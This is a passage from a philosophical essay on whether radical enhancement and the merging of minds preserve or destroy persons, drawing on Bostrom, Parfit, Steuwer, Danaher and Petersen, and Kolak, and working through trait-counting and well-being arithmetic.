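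- The change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones, and leaves the person able to go on using the old ones from time to time.
- It happens gradually, and the person freely and competently chooses each step.
- She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships.
- The change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has far greater powers than an infant and may remember nothing of infancy, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that a life of 200 years would be undesirable because the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves would not last that long. Bostrom replies that the same reasoning would give small children a reason not to become adults. He adds that people can have projects that take centuries,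 and that better memories could keep the connections strong.

The comparison is a better reply to Glannon than to Agar. A two-year-old has few settled values to lose, while a woman of 50 may have spent decades on a marriage, a faith or a cause. Bostrom recognises that such commitments can matter. If Mr Bloggs's deepest commitment is to his wife, and one of her central wishes is that he not become posthuman, the change might be bad for him overall. Bostrom regards this as a special case, since people with greater powers could better keep most of their promises and finish most of their projects.

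His conditions would rule out the body snatchers, who give their victims no choice and replace their values overnight. So he and Agar could agree that this would be a loss and disagree only about whether radical enhancement has to be like it. But a series of free choices isn't a complete safeguard, because a person's values can drift as far as humanity's might over a hundred generations. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies asks whether posthumans should be allowed to remove all their fellow-feeling for mere humans. He thinks preserving a capacity for solidarity would require limits on people's freedom to redesign themselves.

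### Whether persons are still separate

Parfit's view might also change how we weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Critics of utilitarianism appeal to the separateness of persons. A woman may accept a painful operation now to be healthier in old age, because she will benefit herself. If she suffers so that a stranger can be healthier, the stranger's benefit doesn't compensate her. Parfit thought his view made it less important who receives the benefit, and wrote of its effect on him: "Other people are closer." If he is right, it may be easier to believe that new lives can make up for lost ones.

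Steuwer accepts Parfit's claim that identity isn't what matters, but denies that this undermines the separateness of persons. One argument that it does is that a single life is less unified than we thought, because connectedness fades. Perhaps a woman at 20 and the same woman at 80 are almost like two people, so benefits to one can't simply compensate the other. It may then seem that we weigh gains against losses within a life for some reason other than its unity, and that this reason also applies between lives.

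Steuwer replies that continuity matters more than connectedness. If you learned that you would develop Alzheimer's disease and then be tortured, you would be horrified, and the weakening of your memories and plans would hardly make the news less frightening. Steuwer also considers a young woman from a working-class family who expects university to change her greatly. If connectedness were what mattered, she should give less weight to the benefits of her education because a rather different person will enjoy them, which seems absurd. These examples are convincing about changes within a human lifetime. They are less decisive about someone who, five centuries after Conversion, shares almost nothing with her human self, though the prospect of being tortured at that point might still frighten her human self.

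A different argument is that if persons consist of nothing more than bodies, experiences and the relations between them, persons can't matter much. Steuwer answers that the *Mona Lisa* is important even though it consists of pigments on a poplar panel, because the arrangement of the parts matters too. Broome once argued that the relations between the parts of a life add no value. He compared a world containing one person who lives for 80 years with a world containing two people who each live for 40, with lives just like the two halves of hers. He saw no clear reason why the two worlds should differ in value. Steuwer replies that projects and desires extend over time, so cutting a life into pieces can destroy something valuable. A scientist who starts an investigation at 35 and completes it at 60 achieves something that neither half of her life contains.

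The last argument is that we are related to other people in much the same way as to our own future selves, since friends share our beliefs and influence our plans. Steuwer disagrees because he thinks first-personal links are central to what matters in survival, and in the world as it is, separate people don't share them. For example, you can remember tasting your own breakfast, but you can only remember watching your friend eat hers. Your intention to stand up can also move your own legs directly, but not your friend's. He allows that people who regularly exchanged memories and intentions by telepathy would be an exception.

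## Whether merging minds destroys the people who merge

Merger turns eight billion people into one mind, removing every boundary between them at once, whereas telepathy might only blur the boundary between two people. Whether anyone has died depends partly on how completely the minds have joined, because people could lose their privacy and independence long before they lost their separate minds.

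### Four stages of merging

| Stage | What happens | What each person has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging thoughts | People send thoughts and feelings directly from brain to brain | Some privacy |
| Sharing memories | Each person remembers the others' experiences from the inside | A past that only she remembers |
| Deciding as one | The group forms a single set of intentions and acts on it | The ability to refuse or go her own way |
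| A single stream of experience | Only one point of view remains | Any experience that is hers and not everyone's |

A crude version of the first stage already exists. In *When Two Become One* (2024), Zohny and Savulescu describe BrainNet, a 2019 system in which two people watched a game like Tetris and sent a third person their decisions about when to rotate the blocks. The third person, who couldn't see the screen, received the decisions as magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain. The participants lost little, but Zohny and Savulescu worry that closer links could expose people's private thoughts or let one partner dominate the other's mind.

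At the second stage, people would have what Parfit calls q-memories. A q-memory seems like a memory and depends on a real past experience in the way ordinary memories do, but the experience may have been someone else's. A woman with q-memories might vividly recall a wedding and have to work out whose it was.

The last two stages needn't come in this order. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) distinguishes rational unity, in which a group believes, wants and decides as one, from phenomenological unity, in which its members share experiences. A well-run company has some rational unity but no phenomenological unity. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins whose heads and brains are joined, seem to have some phenomenological unity but no rational unity. Each can report what the other's eyes see, but Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana has tried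 to scrape it off her own tongue when Krista was eating it.

There may also be no exact moment at which two minds become one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend the view stated in the title of their paper, *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. If they are right, there may be no answer to whether a pair halfway through merging is one mind or two.

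Joining two streams of experience doesn't have to destroy anyone. Parfit imagines a student who can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam he divides his mind, works on a different calculation with each half, and then reunites it. Neither half is aware of the other's thoughts, but afterwards he remembers both. Nobody dies when the streams rejoin, but both are his and have been apart for only a few minutes, whereas two people who merge have been different all their lives.

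### Parfit on fusion

In Parfit's example of fusion, two people lose consciousness, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up who quasi-remembers both lives. This person keeps the traits of both that are compatible. If Parfit, who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, fuses with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the resulting person will have both tastes and both plans. When traits conflict, they cancel out if they are equally strong, and otherwise the stronger one survives in a weaker form. If one of the two hates red hair and votes Labour while the other loves red hair and votes Conservative, the resulting person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

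Parfit admits that calling fusion death is less absurd than calling division death, because fusion leaves one person who is only partly like you, while division leaves two who are exactly like you. But many people welcome treatments that change their characters, and he thinks only the very self-satisfied would call such changes death. As in marriage, people could choose their partners carefully, perhaps after a "trial fusion", and they would have as much control over what the resulting person did as people about to marry have over what the couple will do. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival can come in degrees.

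Suppose Ann has 100 traits, counting each of her desires, beliefs and plans equally, and shares 90 of them with Beth. Of her other ten, five are compatible with Beth's traits and five conflict with equally strong traits of Beth's. The merged person has the 90 shared traits, five more from Ann and five more from Beth. Ann has kept 95 of her traits, which is probably more than most of us keep over ten years.

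Suppose Ann fuses with Carol instead, and they agree on only 20 traits. If half of the other 80 are compatible, the resulting person has 20 shared traits, 40 from Ann and 40 from Carol. Ann has kept 60 of her traits, and Carol's have replaced the other 40. On Parfit's view, there is no further question of whether Ann still exists.

In Merger, Ann fuses with everybody. Wherever people disagree, the merged mind will end up near the average, and Ann's opinion will have moved that average by about one part in eight billion. The traits that nearly everyone shares, such as fearing pain and enjoying music, will survive. But the merged mind would have had those traits even if Ann had stayed out, so it is hard to count their survival as Ann's survival.

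Without Ann, the merged mind would lack her memories, but they would be a tiny part of what it remembers. If it spent one second thinking about each person's life in turn, it would return to Ann's about every 250 years.

The comparison with marriage also fails, because Ann can't choose her partners if everyone is included, and she would have about as much influence over what the merged mind does as one voter among eight billion.

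Zohny and Savulescu think the speed of a merger matters. A rapid merger might break the direct psychological links between each person and the resulting mind, which they call a kind of death of the old identity. A gradual merger might preserve those links. It would also give people time to adapt or reconsider. But if the same mind results in the end, it contains no more of either person after a slow merger than after a fast one.

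### Organisms and souls

Animalists should care much more about what happens to the bodies. If eight billion people stay where they are and technology links their brains, every organism is still alive, so everyone survives Merger, even though nobody ever has a private thought again. If the mind moves to a machine and the bodies die, nobody survives. Parfit's version is harder for animalists because two organisms grow into one. Unless one absorbs the other, it seems that both cease to exist and a new organism replaces them.

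The first of these verdicts makes survival look much less valuable. Ann's body may keep breathing and digesting for decades after the last experience that was hers alone. An animalist can accept this and say that Ann survives the merger but that it is a disaster for her, as a permanent coma would be.

On the view that each person is an indivisible self, such as a soul, Ann can't survive to the extent of 60%. Nor can two souls become one. If Ann and Beth were both the resulting person, they would have been the same person all along. This leaves several possibilities:

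- One soul has the merged mind's experiences and all the others are gone, in which case Ann's chance of being the survivor is one in eight billion.
- None of the old souls remains, and the merged mind has a new one.
- All eight billion souls remain, and each has the same experiences as the others.

The merged mind couldn't tell which of these had happened, because in every case it would remember being Ann and everyone else.

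### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen defend merging even in an extreme form. In their broad sense, a hivemind exists when individuals together form a further agent that matters morally. In the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the group and no longer have any moral value of their own. To illustrate the narrow kind, they imagine a visit from a collective that absorbs whole civilisations, like the Borg in *Star Trek*, but asks permission first.

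One argument for keeping an open mind is that our commitment to individuals may be a mistake, just as many Europeans of the late 1700s were mistaken to accept slavery and to think women should not have the legal rights of men. But people corrected those mistakes by demanding that the law treat more human beings as individuals, so their success is a poor reason to consider treating nobody as one.

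Danaher and Petersen argue that merging could give us several things we already value. One is intimacy, since even lovers can't fully share their inner lives. They consider the objection that intimacy needs two people, and reply that a broad hivemind would keep some separateness, and that nothing in the idea of intimacy rules out going further, because we want to remove the barriers between us. The first reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a narrow hivemind would give us intimacy, because a man who wants to know his wife completely also wants her to still exist as someone he can know.

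Merging minds could also help solve problems. Modern science needs large teams, and some papers contain more than any one of their authors understands. Finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. This is a good argument for close cooperation, but it supports full merging only if separate minds working together would be much less effective.

*Should The Future Be Human?* uses chess to cast doubt on some people's hope that humans could keep up with AI by merging with it. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Similarly, by the time humans could merge with AI, doing so would probably make the AI worse.

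Danaher and Petersen also think that merging would make us less selfish, because a member of a hivemind would see everyone as part of the same whole. In the narrow kind of hivemind, though, there would be nobody left to favour or neglect. The mind would look after itself, but that wouldn't make it unselfish, since even very selfish people look after themselves.

Lastly, they think merging could add meaning to our lives by making us part of something larger. They also think it might let us take part in a much longer life, as companies outlive their founders, though a company's survival would be little comfort to a founder who wanted to go on living.

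Danaher and Petersen answer three objections to their hivemind proposal. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie argue that we can't easily give up individualism. Korsgaard thinks a human body has to act as one agent because it can only do one thing at a time, and Christie points out that humans are physically separate organisms, unlike the members of a bee colony. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could change these facts. They add that some people, including many Buddhists, already have little sense of a lasting self, and that a hivemind might simply be a larger individual.

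Critics may also point to communist and nationalist regimes that sacrificed millions of people to the group. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes weren't trying to create a group mind, and that they used force, which would have to be ruled out in any merging of minds.

The last objection is that nobody can validly agree to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is terrible partly because the slave is still an individual but has no freedom. If members of a hivemind are still individuals, they should be free to leave. If joining dissolves them as individuals, it is more like consensual euthanasia or suicide, and anyone who thinks people can rationally consent to those should think they can consent to joining. Danaher and Petersen recommend trying milder forms of merging first.

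This reply may succeed as a defence of consent, but making it means conceding that full merging could end the self. Most people who accept euthanasia accept it as an escape from suffering, while the people in Merger have good lives ahead of them. On this description, Merger consists of billions of voluntary deaths, which only something very valuable could justify. Danaher and Petersen also present the hivemind as one good way to live among many, whereas in Merger it is the only way left.

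### How happy one mind would have to be

On the total view, we can work out how good the merged mind's life would have to be. If N people have an average well-being of w each, a single mind matches them only if:

well-being of the merged mind = N × w

To have as much well-being as eight billion people, the merged mind would have to be eight billion times as well off as the average person. If it were only a thousand times as well off, it would have as much well-being as a thousand average people, or one eight-millionth of the original total. A long life wouldn't easily make up the difference. A mind as well off as the average person would need eight billion years to enjoy as much as eight billion people enjoy in one year, and the Sun will engulf the Earth before then.

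The sum counts each stream of experience once. If all eight billion people survive and share one stream, perhaps we should count it once for each of them. Then the total could stay the same even if the merged mind were only as happy as an average person.

Our reactions to simpler cases conflict about whether we should count pains or the subjects who feel them. Suppose you and a friend both feel whatever happens to your left hand, and someone hits it with a hammer. There is only one pain, but it seems about as bad as two people each being hit, which suggests that we should count subjects. However, some philosophers think that many overlapping parts of your body, such as all of you except one cell, are conscious too. If so, a large person contains more subjects than a small one. Surely hitting her hand isn't worse for that reason, which suggests that we should count pains instead.

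Some philosophers reconcile these reactions by counting experiences but holding that most of a sensation's value or disvalue comes from its effects on the rest of a mind. The hammer blow is bad largely because it does things like cause fear and interrupt plans. You and your friend have separate fears and plans, so there are two bad states of mind even though there is only one sensation. Similarly, the single taste of ketchup contributes to one pleasant experience and one unpleasant one in the Hogans' case. The overlapping parts of a single body, by contrast, share nearly everything, so we should count their suffering only once.

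Applied to merging, this means that the total falls as people's minds overlap more. Suppose each of N people has a well-being of 1, and a fraction s of it comes from states that all of them share. If we count shared states once:

total well-being = N(1 − s) + s

| Fraction shared | Total for eight billion people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion |
| 0.5 | About 4 billion |
| 0.99 | About 80 million |
| 1 | 1 |

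The total would therefore barely fall if people only exchanged thoughts, but it would nearly vanish if they came to share every experience, unless sharing made those experiences vastly better.

The same way of counting gives an odd result for suffering. If two patients each needed an agonising operation and doctors fused their minds until it was over, there would be one agony instead of two. But each patient would feel as much pain as before, if both still existed to feel it. Someone with a person-affecting view will say that the doctors have helped neither patient. By the same reasoning, they might say that Merger is worse for nobody if everyone survives in it and enjoys it.

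### What ends when only one mind is left

Suppose everyone survives the merger, and the merged mind is as happy as the total view requires. It still has no friends. It may remember millions of friendships, each from both sides, but a widow who remembers her marriage perfectly is no longer married. Love between people also ends, along with gifts, jokes told to someone who hasn't heard them, and every plan that involved somebody else.

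The essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* says that a group mind may be "the murder of billions", because it would condense all our experiences into a single stream. Calling this murder assumes that nobody survives, or that somebody forces people to join. But the essay also proposes a "Shakespeare test", which applies even if everyone joins willingly and survives. A future civilisation passes if it still contains anything like what Shakespeare wrote about, including lovers, enemies, parents and children, and can still appreciate his plays. The merged mind might understand *Romeo and Juliet* better than any of us, since it would remember being in love millions of times, but it could never fall in love again.

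The loss of disagreement is less obviously bad. The merged mind could still be undecided, and there would be no wars. But people who disagree can correct each other. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A single mind that considers a question three times gains nothing if it makes the same mistake each time. The merged mind might be so intelligent that it seldom needs correcting, but nobody else would be there to notice its mistakes.

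An article from the Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, makes a related point about the television series *Pluribus*, in which a woman named Carol lives among the members of a contented hive. It argues that imposing a group's desires on an individual is itself a harm, and that what the group wants is sometimes not worth wanting. In Merger, no one remains outside the group, so it can't impose its desires on anyone, but there is also no one to tell it that it wants the wrong things.

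If only one mind remains, consent between separate parties also disappears. Losing some of what depends on separateness would be no great loss. We need contracts, courts and fair shares because separate people have conflicting interests, just as we need hospitals because people fall ill, and a world that didn't need them might be better. But friendship isn't a remedy for separateness in the way that contracts and courts are, since nobody wants to become one person with her best friend so that she no longer needs a friend.

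Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind is a larger individual. If they are right, and everyone merged into a thousand minds, each made from eight million people, those minds could still love, tease and contradict each other, and refuse each other's proposals. Even two minds would be enough for friendship. The final merger, from two minds to one, would end all of this, however large or happy the last mind was.

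### Whether there was only ever one subject

A few philosophers would say that Merger removes nobody because we are all already the same person. Kolak (2004), in *I Am You*, calls this view open individualism. He contrasts it with closed individualism, the ordinary belief that each of us is a separate person who lasts through time, and with empty individualism, the view that no such lasting persons exist, which he attributes to Buddha, Hume and Parfit. Kolak thinks the ordinary belief is incoherent, so you are either everyone or no one, and he thinks "everyone" better explains who we are. He admits that many readers will find this absurd.

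As a schoolboy, the physicist Freeman Dyson came to the same view and called it Cosmic Unity. He thought it would end war, because people would realise that killing others meant killing themselves.

If open individualism is true, the same subject exists before and after Merger, but this is also true of any murder that leaves someone conscious alive. The victims in Turnover would live on as the new humans who grow up after them, even if those humans remembered nothing about them. So if open individualism isn't a good reason to stop worrying about being killed, it isn't a good reason to stop worrying about Merger either.

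The main objection to the view is that our experiences are separate. When you burn your hand, I feel nothing. In the chapter *Identity borders*, Kolak replies that none of the borders people usually draw between persons, including differences in body, psychology and the unity of consciousness, necessarily separates one person from another. Parfit's exam gives this some support, because the student is one person even though each half of his mind is unaware of what the other is thinking.

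But the student has one body and soon reunites his mind. Parfit himself thinks that if the halves stayed apart permanently and developed differently, there would be less and less point in calling them one person. Even if a mental border doesn't always separate persons, it may still separate you from me.

Kolak's arguments may instead show that the subject of experience isn't the sort of thing anyone can count. If so, it is no truer to say that there is one subject than that there are eight billion. Merger would then remove no subjects, but only because there was never a number of them to reduce.

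Even if Kolak is right that we are all the same subject, there are eight billion streams of experience, and Merger leaves only one. That subject would lose nearly all the well-being in those lives unless the remaining stream were billions of times better than the average life.
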